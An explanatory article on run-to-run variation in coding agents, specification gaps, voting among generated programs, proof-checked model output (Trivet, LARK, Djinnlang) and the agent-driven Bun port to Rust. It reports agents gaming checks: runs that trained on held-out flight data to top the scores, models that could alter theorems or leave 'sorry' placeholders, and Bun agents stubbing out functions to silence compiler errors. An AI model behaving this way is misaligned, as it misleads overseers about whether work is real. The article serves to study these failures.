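In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which are real issues from open-source projects with tests for the repairs. They ran each task ten times with every combination of three downloadable models, two sets of supporting software and two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 runs. Repeated runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Depending on the setup, the best of the ten runs had a success rate 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher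 than the worst.

Setting the temperature to zero did not make the agents more consistent, and it made one of them much worse. With the same software, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for this kind of work, solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero.

An overall score can also stay nearly constant while many individual results change. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, unintentionally tested this with two setups that differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt. The first attempts ran under the same conditions, but at temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one setup and failed in the other. For a second model, the figure was 12.7%.

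The variation is even larger on open-ended work. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) reports three runs of nine combinations of agent and model on 65 tasks to make software faster. Depending on the combination, 23% to 51% of the tasks scored zero in one run and above zero in another.

The newest models may vary less from run to run. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a test on 32 web applications, the overall grade of Claude Fable 5 had a standard deviation of 0.004 across three runs, compared with about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. However, three runs is a small sample, and averaging the grade over all the applications can hide changes like those in *WatchPoint*. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

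### Wording, errors and readings

Two programs written from the same request may differ only in harmless ways, such as variable names or the order of independent steps, and these differences don't need fixing. They may also differ because one has an error and fails to do what the request clearly asks. Better models or better tests can reduce such errors. Or the request may be underspecified, in which case only the person who wrote it can choose between the programs.

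Here is an example adapted from a real coding session at Meta. A tool deletes the leftover records of closed accounts, and each account has two lists of records. The request includes the instruction "Skip accounts with empty lists." A model could turn this into either of these lines of Python:

`if not first or not second: continue`

`if not first and not second: continue`

In Python, `not first` is true when the first list is empty, and `continue` moves on to the next account. The version with `or` therefore skips an account if either list is empty, while the version with `and` skips it only if both are.

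| First list | Second list | Version with `or` | Version with `and` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 records | 2 records | Deletes 5 | Deletes 5 |
| 3 records | Empty | Leaves 3 behind | Deletes 3 |
| Empty | 2 records | Leaves 2 behind | Deletes 2 |
| Empty | Empty | Nothing to delete | Nothing to delete |

Someone who wants every leftover record deleted needs `and`. Someone who suspects that an empty list means the data failed to load might prefer `or`, so that nothing is deleted until a person has checked. The two programs behave differently although only one word differs. Renaming every variable in either program would change much more of its text without changing its behavior. Tests would not reveal the difference between `and` and `or` if each test account's two lists were both full or both empty.

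*AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) describes a code change after which the program was supposed to stop only when two lists were both empty. The developer's summary of the change did not state this rule, and an agent that rebuilt the change from the summary produced a program that stopped as soon as either list was empty. An agent working from a fuller specification that stated the rule got it right.

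The researchers then measured the effect of such gaps on 72 real coding tasks at Meta. For each task, a model read the developer's conversation with the coding assistant and the finished code, then wrote a specification in English. An agent that had seen neither the conversation nor the finished code rebuilt the change from that specification and the rest of the project's files. The maximum score was six, with three points for tests, two for a list of required behaviours and one for a model's overall judgement.

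Rebuilds from the developers' own summaries scored 4.23 on average, and rebuilds from the fuller specifications scored 5.06. The agent and the scoring were the same, so the difference came from the text. The fuller specifications recovered almost half of the points lost with the summaries. Revising the weak specifications raised the average to 5.74, although each revision also gave the agent another try.

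These figures probably overstate what an ordinary user could gain by writing more. The developers wrote their summaries for colleagues who could see the code, and the model wrote its specifications after the code existed. Someone requesting a new program can't look at the finished version to see which details will matter. The tests were also a weak check of correctness. They passed 58% of the time on code from before the change, which lacked the new behaviour entirely. The list of required behaviours was a much stricter check, and the old code never passed it.

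Paltenghi and Chandra also had agents rebuild each change three times from the same specification and compared the text of the results. Pairs of successful rebuilds had an average similarity of 0.89, where 1 means identical, and pairs of failed ones 0.86. The researchers conclude that a gap in the specification tends to lead separate agents to the same wrong solution. Similar text is weak evidence of similar behaviour, as the example with `or` and `and` shows. But if the researchers are right, running a request again will often repeat a misunderstanding instead of exposing it.

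Closing every gap can take a lot of writing. *Disposable Implementations* (2026) describes an experiment by Bartz-Beielstein, who deleted a 239-line module from a forecasting library and had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild it three times from records of its purpose and intended behavior. All three versions passed the 37 checks. But the records ran to 805 lines, and 352 lines without the code for the checks, which is still longer than the module. The specifications in *AfterVibe*, by contrast, were on average 5.6 times shorter than the code changes they described. One likely reason is that the agents could find naming conventions, settings and much else in the project's existing files.

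### Using disagreement to find mistakes

Repeated generation can expose some mistakes before anyone reads the code. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define a model's incoherence I on a task as the chance that two programs it writes will give different outputs for a randomly chosen input. Its error E is the chance that one program's output is wrong. As in the Csmith tests of compilers, nobody has to know the right answer to see that two different outputs can't both be right. The chance of a difference therefore can't exceed the two programs' chances of error added together:

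I ≤ 2E

If pairs of programs disagree on 10% of inputs, at least 5% of outputs are wrong. The researchers tested 16 models on two sets of short exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, with ten programs per task. Disagreement revealed about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors, and raised no false alarms. Generating 50 programs per task instead of ten raised the detection rate by only eight percentage points. The method can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time, because all the programs then agree.

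The inequality also assumes that each task has only one correct behaviour. Suppose half the programs for the account-cleaning request use `or` and half use `and`. For an account with one empty list, two programs picked at random will disagree half the time, so the inequality implies that at least a quarter of the outputs are wrong. But if the user would accept either version, none of the outputs are wrong.

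The disagreement is still useful because it identifies a specific account that the programs treat differently. Asking the user "Should the tool delete these three records?" takes much less effort than reading both programs, and the answer shows which reading they meant. But if all the programs happen to use `or`, there is no disagreement to prompt the question.

### What an average hides

The usual way to report a model's success is the average over many tasks in one run. Pass^k is stricter: it is the chance that the model succeeds on all of k independent attempts at the same task. If pᵢ is the chance of success on task i and there are N tasks, then

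pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Nᵏ) / N

A model with a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of solving a given task eight times in a row. A second model that always solves 90 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other ten will solve 90% of the tasks eight times in a row. Both models average 90%, but a team could try the second model on each kind of task, find out where it fails and rely on it for the rest. With the first model, the team couldn't learn much about the next attempt from one success.

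Researchers can estimate pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in eight runs out of ten, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 56 of them contain no failure, so the estimated pass^5 for that task is 56/252, or 22%. The estimated pass@5, the chance of at least one success in five runs, is 100%, because any five of the ten runs include at least three successes.

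This table gives the results for two of the setups Bjarnason and colleagues tested. The last column is what pass^5 would be if the model were equally likely to succeed on every task.

| Model | At least one success in five | Average success | Five successes in five | If every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 76.2% | 63.5% | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 52.9% | 34.4% | 15.5% | 0.5% |

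Devstral-2 is closer to the imaginary model that always or never succeeds on a given task, since it solved nearly half the tasks in all five attempts. But it solved another 27% only some of the time, which is the difference between the first and third percentages. For DeepSWE-preview, the weaker model, that figure was 37%.

A model's results can be consistent and still be poor. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 0 if half its runs succeed, 0.64 if 90% do, and 1 if all or none do. A model that never solved anything would therefore get a perfect score. Similarly, *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve code without changing what it does, found that some agents' results hardly varied over five runs because the agents consistently achieved little.

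The gap between occasional and consistent success also exists on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google study, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Among 12 models compared in detail, the least consistent scored 18.6%, although all 12 got at least one correct answer in at least 98.5% of the families.

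The models could therefore answer almost every question, but not consistently. Some caution is necessary because the researchers chose starting questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved interpreting images. None of the questions required an agent to write a program over many steps. But the questions do have definite answers, so different readings of a request can explain little of the inconsistency, most of which must be error.

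How much pass^k matters depends on how people use the output. A programmer who saves a generated file needs only one good run and a way to recognise it, but a team that treats the prompt as its source code and regenerates the program every week needs every run to be good. If each run has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all 52 weekly runs in a year are right is 0.9⁵², or about 0.4%.

### Voting among programs

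In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar argued that engineers can build reliable systems from unreliable parts. The simplest way to try this with generated programs is to run three and take a majority vote on each output. Suppose each program is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right 72.9% of the time (0.9³) and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time (3 × 0.9² × 0.1), so the vote is right 97.2% of the time.

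Shared errors quickly reduce the gain from voting. Suppose the programs are still right 90% of the time, but half of their errors come from a misunderstanding they all share. Every program is then wrong on 5% of the inputs, where voting can't help. If they err independently on the rest, the vote is right 94.2% of the time overall. Adding more programs could not raise this above 95%.

Engineers proposed voting among separately written programs in the 1970s and called it N-version programming. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether such programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decided from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same requirements without talking to one another. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would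 have if their errors had been independent.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. The researchers gave the original specification to 23 models, through five agent systems such as Claude Code and Codex, and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 screening tests. The researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of their own reference program.

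Twenty-seven of the programs, more than half, made no errors. The others failed together much too often for their errors to be independent. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if errors were independent. Using different programming languages or agents didn't eliminate these shared failures. When both programs in a pair made errors, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent system and 55% of pairs from different systems.

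Most of the shared failures came from the same geometric mistake. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), a circle of radius 2 is big enough, but the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5. If the limit is a radius of 2.2, the points fit, but the faulty programs give the wrong answer.

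Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this mistake doesn't fit that description well, because the question about the circle has a definite answer. A smaller group of failures came from a real ambiguity in the specification, which allowed two ways of measuring an angle. These are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when a program treats nearly equal numbers as equal.

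Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group 419 times. If the errors had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once. Voting removed mistakes that only one program in a group made, but not those that two or more shared. Each combination of agent, model and language supplied only one program, so the experiment doesn't show how well voting would work with three runs of the same model. Those runs would probably share even more of their mistakes.

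A vote also can't determine what the user meant by an underspecified request. If two account-cleanup programs use `or` and one uses `and`, `or` wins even if the user meant `and`.

### Choosing the best attempt

Haldar's proposal relied on specifications, tests and feedback, which can pick out a good program even if most attempts are bad. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) show how well this can work when success is measured numerically. They gave agents a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late and asked them to improve it. The score was the chance that the program would rank a randomly chosen late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights withheld from the agents. The starting program scored 0.715.

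The researchers ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Scores from identical runs had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, which was larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' average scores. A team that tried each agent a few times would have had little chance of ranking them correctly. Choosing among attempts was much easier. Keeping the best of three, as judged on a separate set of flights, raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as the average gain of 0.0091 from switching to a larger model.

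The selection worked only because Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also checked how each program got its score. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules about data, for instance by training on the flights set aside for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. A team that kept the top result without checking it would probably have picked a rule-breaker whenever its runs included one. The researchers ran automatic checks on every program and then read the code that the checks flagged.

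Even the delivered programs that followed the rules kept only about a third of their improvement over the starting code when tested on data from the following year's flights.

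## Language models whose output must pass a proof check

The most literal test of a language model as a compiler is to give it C code and ask for assembly. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler*, tried this with four models from 2024. Their benchmark, CompilerEval, has 20 small numerical routines, such as matrix multiplication and image rotation. The researchers collected 200 attempts at each routine, ran the assembly, and compared its results with those of versions built by ordinary compilers.

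The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded in 27.85% of attempts for ordinary PC processors and 35.02% for ARM processors, which have simpler instructions. Most failures were obvious. Of the 18,375 errors across the four models, 88% stopped the assembly from becoming a runnable program, often because it contained an invalid instruction. Only 3% came from programs that ran to the end and gave a wrong result, which a user could miss.

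The scores are now mainly of historical interest. Later in 2025, Fang, Wen and colleagues, in *QiMeng-NeuComBack*, raised a model's success rate from 44% to 64% for PC processors by having it debug its own assembly and improve its own prompt. The model started from LLVM's internal form of each program instead of from C. The 64% is a rough figure because it represents only 16 correct programs, but 14 of them ran faster than the versions Clang produced at a high optimisation setting. Current models would probably do much better.

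A higher score would still not let anyone use the assembly unread, because users of a model that is right 99 times in 100 don't know which program is wrong. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 studies, distinguishes between models that choose from a compiler's existing optimisations and models that rewrite the code themselves. The existing optimisations are already valid, so a poor choice among them can make a program slower but not wrong. Code that a model has rewritten needs its own check because it may contain errors.

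### Checking each translation

Leroy's proof covers every program that CompCert compiles successfully. Nobody has such a theorem for a language model, but translation validation does not need one. Amir Pnueli and colleagues proposed this method in 1998, and George Necula adapted it to an optimising compiler in 2000. It checks each output separately instead of proving the translator correct. Given a source program P and an output T, a checker tries to prove that T preserves the semantics of P. People can use T if the check succeeds; otherwise, they discard it and ask for another. The argument doesn't depend on where T came from, so the translator can be a compiler with known bugs or a model running at a high temperature. Randomness affects how many attempts it takes to get an acceptable output, but not whether an accepted output is correct.

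Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, state that new LLVM code must give the same result as the original wherever the original result is well defined, but has more freedom where it is undefined. An optimiser may therefore replace `x + 1 > x` in the `grows` function with 1. It may not do the reverse, because a function that always returns 1 is well defined at 2,147,483,647 and `x + 1 > x` isn't. A checker can report that number as a counterexample.

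The standard checker for LLVM, Alive2, turns the rule into a logical formula and uses a solver to search for an input that breaks the rule. Singh, Feng and Saha (2026), in *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, connected Alive2 to a model they had trained to put off calculations until a program needs the results. When Alive2 rejected a rewrite, the model received the reason and tried again. On LLVM's own test programs, with more than 8,000 functions, the researchers observed no change in behaviour. However, passing the check did not ensure that a rewrite was useful, and about three-quarters of the programs ran slower than with Wyvern, the hand-written optimiser the model had learned from.

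Alive2 follows a loop only for a fixed number of repetitions, so it can miss an error that appears later, and it runs out of time on some complicated arithmetic. Liao and colleagues avoid these limits for some code by having a model write proofs in Lean, a proof assistant like the one Leroy used for CompCert. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), the system's chief architect, emphasises that a small core program checks every Lean proof and that other people can export a proof and check it independently. Users therefore do not have to trust the model that wrote the proof. If the model makes a mistake, Lean rejects the proof and the user loses only time and money.

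Liao and colleagues' system, Trivet, searches simultaneously for a proof that a rewrite is correct and for an input that shows it is wrong. In a test on 148 LLVM rewrites, Trivet proved all 74 valid ones and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Lean checked every verdict, so Trivet failed to decide the remaining case rather than giving a wrong answer. Alive2 had timed out on ten of the valid rewrites.

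Trivet accepts a proof that a rewrite is correct only if the proof has no steps left as `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and relies on no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones. The theorem and the code it describes must also stay unchanged; otherwise, a model could pass the check by changing what it had to prove.

### Existing code as the specification

Translation validation needs a source program with a fixed meaning, and existing software provides one. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 189 short Lean functions and asked it to make them faster. For each function f, the agent had to supply a replacement f′ and a proof that f(x) = f′(x) for every valid input x. It succeeded on 156 of the functions.

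One of the functions finds the length of the longest increasing sequence that can be made by deleting items from a list. For 2, 9, 4, 7, the answer is 3, from 2, 4, 7. The original function tries both keeping and skipping each item, which can mean 2ⁿ combinations for a list of n items, or about a billion for a list of 30. The agent's version builds a table, which takes roughly n² steps, or 900 for the same list. It ran more than 4,000 times faster in the researchers' tests, and the proof guarantees that it returns the same answer as the original for every list. But the median speed-up across all 189 functions was about 12%.

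With this arrangement, nobody has to write a specification, but the replacement keeps the old program's mistakes. If the original function returns 4 where its users need 3, the replacement must also return 4.

A proof also covers only the step it describes. Ye and colleagues wanted to optimise complete applications, but few exist in Lean, so other agents first converted programs from C, C++, Go and Rust. These conversions were tested against the originals but not proved correct. Across 40 programs, the Lean versions passed 87.7% of the tests that the originals passed. The researchers then optimised 17 of the Lean versions and proved all 92 rewritten functions equal to the Lean functions they replaced, but these proofs can't reveal a mistake in the conversion. The optimised applications typically ran about seven times slower than the originals.

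Several groups are applying the method to the GPU kernels that run language models. Tests can miss errors in these kernels, and Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 39.5% of those that one test-based optimisation system had accepted. In *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), the specification is a calculation written with PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. A model writes a fast version for the GPU, and agents write a Lean proof that the two are equivalent.

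The main example in *LARK* is a matrix multiplication kernel of about 300 lines that lacks one instruction. That instruction would make each thread wait until the others have finished reading shared data before overwriting it. The kernel can pass every test without it, because the threads on a particular chip may happen to finish in the right order. But the proof fails, and the failure identifies two threads that use the same memory cell.

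To test how strict the check was, the researchers made 42 small changes to verified kernels. Each change altered what the kernel did, and LARK rejected all 42. They also tried ten kernels from widely used software. Nine passed, but the researchers had to adapt the code slightly, so each theorem is about the adapted version. LARK rejected the tenth because one thread could read a cell while another was writing to it. The fault was harmless because the kernel discards that value.

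LARK's proofs treat every number as exact, so they ignore rounding and the order of addition. Two kernels could therefore both have valid proofs yet produce different logits, and a model at temperature zero could write different text with each. The researchers state that the guarantee does not cover rounding, which they leave to tests.

Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, prove that a GPU kernel is equivalent to a PyTorch calculation for the rounded numbers that computers use. They found faulty kernels that had passed ordinary tests and would also have passed a proof about exact numbers. Their proofs assume that functions such as the exponential give identical results in both programs. This may not hold if the PyTorch calculation runs on an ordinary processor, which may round these functions differently from a GPU.

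### A specification with exactly one answer

New software has no older version to serve as its specification, so someone has to write the specification, and it may omit requirements. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it and is much easier to prove correct than a real sorting program.

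In *Djinnlang* (September 2026), Simon Henniger, Stephen Chong and Nada Amin of Harvard University describe a language that does not allow such gaps. A Djinnlang program is a list of constraints on the output. A conventional program, the translator, converts the constraints into definitions and proof obligations in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker called the verifier. A proof obligation is a statement that must be proved before the system will accept the program.

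A model working through a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, then writes the code and the proofs. The verifier checks them, and the agent uses the verifier's error messages to revise the work until everything passes. Dafny's compiler turns the result into a runnable program. To prevent cheating, the system translates the specification again before each check and confirms that every obligation in the model's file still matches the new translation character for character. It also rejects files that contain certain Dafny commands for skipping a proof.

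Let x stand for the inputs and o for an output. Let pre(x) be the conditions that valid inputs meet, and q(x, o) the constraints that connect inputs to outputs. The unambiguity obligation is

∀ x, o₁, o₂: pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⟹ o₁ = o₂

The symbol ∀ means "for all", ∧ means "and", and ⟹ means "implies". If the specification allows two outputs for the same valid input, they must be equal. A specification that allowed no output at all would also meet this condition, so Djinnlang requires a proof of existence as well:

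∀ x: pre(x) ⟹ ∃ o: q(x, o)

Here ∃ means "there is". Together, the two obligations ensure that each valid input has exactly one acceptable output. This is stricter than the C standard, which sometimes allows a compiler to implement any of several behaviours.

*Djinnlang* illustrates this with a function that finds the largest number in a list. After a line that names the function and another that requires the list to have at least one item, the specification has two constraints:

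`r in list`

`for x in list: x <= r`

The result r must be in the list, and every item x must be less than or equal to r. Neither line gives a method for finding r. For the list 3, 7, 5, only 7 meets both constraints. The table shows what would happen if the programmer changed the constraints.

| Change | Results allowed for 3, 7, 5 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | Accepted |
| Leave out `r in list` | 7, 8, 9 and every larger number | Rejected as ambiguous |
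| Leave out `x <= r` | 3, 5 or 7 | Rejected as ambiguous |
| Add `r <= x` | None | Rejected because no result exists |
| Replace `x <= r` with `r <= x` | 3 | Accepted |

In the three rejected cases, an obligation is false, so no model could prove it. The last version has exactly one result for every list, so the verifier accepts it. This version is the dangerous one because its function is named `max` but returns the minimum.

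Henniger and colleagues' remedy is for programmers to state requirements redundantly. For example, a programmer could add the line `r >= list[0]`, which requires the result to be at least as large as the first item. This changes nothing in the correct specification, but under the reversed one, the result for the list 7, 3 would have to be at most 3 and at least 7. No number meets both requirements, so the system would reject the specification. The redundancy helps only if the programmer doesn't make the same mistake twice. Someone who had misunderstood which number to return would probably write `r <= list[0]`, which is consistent with the reversed specification.

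Programmers also have to settle questions they may not care about. A Sudoku puzzle with too few clues can have many solutions, and most people would be happy with any of them. The specification in *Djinnlang* must identify one, so it requires the solution that comes first when they are sorted as sequences of digits. The researchers would like to relax this requirement for minor matters, such as the exact wording of error messages.

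### Same answers, different speeds

The researchers had Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra implement three specifications: a Sudoku solver, a file compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language. Both models proved all 256 obligations. The table shows how long each model took to produce its first accepted version and the cost at the model's list price.

| Program | Lines of specification | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
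|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solver | 70 | 1.8 hours, $51 | 13 minutes, $4.31 |
| Compressor | 81 | 6.3 hours, $236 | 23 minutes, $8.87 |
| Interpreter | 166 | 1.3 hours, $73 | 13 minutes, $3.02 |

The largest test was Djinnlang's own translator, whose specification has 4,088 lines. GPT-6 Astra proved its 2,106 obligations over several days for an estimated $1,950. The resulting translator had 4,715 lines of code and 31,823 lines of proof. It then reproduced its own obligations exactly and checked its own proof.

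The specification allows only one output for each valid input, so the two models' programs must give the same output. Any difference in their code is like the difference between GCC's two versions of `increment`. This supports Van Doren's view that randomness is not the main obstacle, since the method did not require the models or the agents to be repeatable, and they were not. A programmer could delete one model's code, have another model rewrite it and get a program that returns the same answers.

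But the speed could differ greatly. After the first accepted versions, the researchers gave each model one round to speed up its programs under the same obligations. These are some of the running times in seconds.

| Task | Claude Fable 5.1, first version | Claude Fable 5.1, faster version | GPT-6 Astra, first version | GPT-6 Astra, faster version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudoku puzzles | 0.65 | 0.13 | Over 900 | 47.84 |
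| Compressing 4 MB of text | 0.91 | 0.63 | Crashed | 25.63 |
| A billion interpreter steps | 76.9 | 18.5 | 211.7 | 189.3 |

Even after the extra round, GPT-6 Astra's Sudoku solver took about 370 times as long to run as Claude's. The unambiguity rule had removed all variation in what the programs compute, but their speed could still differ. The comparison is not a fair ranking of the models, because Claude worked far longer. Including the extra round, the three programs took Claude 21 hours and cost $1,026, compared with 33 minutes and about $47 for GPT-6 Astra.

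Claude's faster interpreter took another 12 hours and $546 to produce, so a team that had paid for it would want to keep the code. A regenerated interpreter would give the same answers but might not be as fast.

### Where the guarantee stops

The compressor that crashed had passed every proof check. After about a tenth of a second, it ran out of stack (the memory a program uses to keep track of unfinished function calls). The proof assumes unlimited memory, which the real computer didn't have. CompCert's theorem doesn't cover memory use either, but a good C compiler makes roughly similar choices each time, so programmers know from experience what to expect. Memory use is harder to predict when a model can choose any algorithm.

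Security can also depend on properties that the specification leaves out. A fully verified encryption program could reveal its key through small differences in its running time. A malicious model could write a program that gives correct answers but becomes extremely slow on certain inputs, which an attacker could send to a server. Henniger and colleagues plan to add ways to specify performance. Djinnlang also cannot describe programs whose threads share changing data, which excludes much server software.

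Mistakes in the specification are harder to rule out. While the researchers were writing the translator's specification, the system exposed four bugs in it, each through an obligation that was impossible to prove. The system can't expose a mistake if the specification still allows exactly one answer, as in the reversed version of `max`, so someone has to read the specification. A language model also wrote the specifications for the three test programs, and the researchers checked them by hand.

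Checking a specification instead of the program may not reduce the amount of reading much. GPT-6 Astra's first compressor had 72 lines of code and a specification of 81 lines, and its Sudoku solver had 76 lines of code and a specification of 70. Claude's programs were longer, at 448 and 303 lines. The main saving may be that a person who checks a specification doesn't have to follow an algorithm step by step. However, a specification's lines look like ordinary code but all hold at once, in no particular order, and the researchers admit that this can mislead people.

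The guarantee also relies on a trusted base that includes the translator, the Dafny verifier and the two tools beneath it, and the code that connects the program to the outside world. A bug in the verifier is more dangerous here than in ordinary use. A person who writes a proof usually believes it and rarely finds a case where the checker is wrong, but a model makes hundreds of attempts and keeps whatever passes, including any that pass because of a bug. Similarly, the seven highest scores among the programs for predicting late flights all came from runs that had broken the rules. Trivet's trusted base for proof checking is smaller, because Lean's small core checks the finished proof.

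Finally, the model may find neither a proof nor a contradiction. The programmer then doesn't know whether the specification is impossible to satisfy, the proof is hard or the model is too weak, whereas an ordinary compiler that rejects a program usually points to a line. The model reached an answer for all four programs, but four is a small number. Djinnlang took up to six hours and $236 for 81 lines, so it suits software that people write once and depend on for years. Both the time and the price should fall as models improve.

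### What people must still read in a checked proof

Several of these problems don't arise in mathematics, because nobody has to run a proof on real data. Any correct proof establishes the theorem, whatever its length, so differences between correct proofs do no harm.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model had solved or made progress on 372 problems. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, and that OpenAI warned that results without a formal version might contain errors. The results have been verified to different degrees, and someone has to read the whole argument for any result that has no formal proof.

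The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes. Three withdrawals in one day are weak evidence of the overall error rate, since few people could have read many of the manuscripts by then. Lean rejects a proof if a sign error breaks one of its steps, but if the error is in the theorem's statement, Lean checks the statement as written, which may be provable but not what the mathematician meant.

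The twin prime conjecture is a good example of how small such an error can be. It holds that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. In other words, for every number n there is a larger prime p such that p + 2 is also prime. Here are two attempts to write this formally, where n and p are whole numbers from 0 upwards:

`∀ n, ∃ p, p > n ∧ Prime p ∧ Prime (p + 2)`

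`∀ n, ∃ p, p > n → Prime p ∧ Prime (p + 2)`

The version with `p > n ∧` is correct. The version with `p > n →` requires only that *if* p is larger than n, then p and p + 2 are prime. Choosing p = 0 satisfies this for every n. Since 0 is never larger than n, neither number has to be prime. Lean would correctly accept the proof, which takes a line or two. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted a theorem named `twin_primes` could believe that a model had proved the conjecture.

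The meaning of a statement also depends on its definitions, including familiar ones that readers may not think to check. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0, because natural numbers can't be negative, so a formula copied from a paper may change meaning. If no object can satisfy a definition, any claim about "every" such object is true, because no counterexample exists. *LARK* guards against this by including a proof that its theorems' assumptions can be met.

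Some mistakes in a theorem's statement become apparent because they make it impossible to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone left out the word "positive", the statement would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and no model could prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because it makes the proof easier. Djinnlang's unambiguity rule catches many specifications that are too weak, but mathematics has no equivalent rule, because a weak statement can still be a valid theorem.

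How much a person must still read depends on the subject. Ye and colleagues note that Fermat's Last Theorem now has a complete proof in Lean. Its statement fits on one line and uses only basic arithmetic, so a reader can check it in a few minutes without following any of the proof. A theorem in a newer field may depend on dozens of definitions, each of which uses others. If they come from Lean's shared library, many people have already used them and had a chance to notice mistakes, much as the users of a C compiler do. If a model wrote new definitions, someone who understands the field has to read every one and compare the finished statement with the original problem.

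## Large programs shipped without line-by-line reading

Few large programs have a formal specification, let alone a proof that they meet it. Teams that ship code from language models without reading all of it rely mainly on tests. One of the best-documented cases is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and gets more than 22 million downloads a month.

In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to replace its 535,496 lines of Zig with Rust in 11 days. Zig programmers must release memory themselves, and Bun often crashed or leaked memory because its code released memory too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the port in detail. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he did much of the port with a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable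 5. He therefore has an interest in how the port is judged, though his account is frank about what went wrong.

### How the agents divided the work

Sumner wanted a mechanical port, in which each Rust file keeps the structure and behaviour of the Zig file it replaces, with cleanup left for later. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how Zig patterns should translate into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. A group of agents then worked out when the program should release each piece of memory and recorded the answers in a table. Sumner read over both documents and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

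For each task, one agent wrote the Rust code, two reviewed it for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers were also copies of Claude, but they saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code asked a library to close a connection later, then immediately freed the connection's memory. The code compiled and looked plausible, but the library would have used the freed memory. A reviewer caught the mistake. At the peak, 64 agents were working at once and producing about 1,300 lines a minute.

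None of this code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and some agents got rid of errors by replacing functions with stubs, which compile but do nothing. Sumner gave the reviewers a new rule instead of repairing the stubs by hand. They were to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it. A few hours later the stubs stopped appearing.

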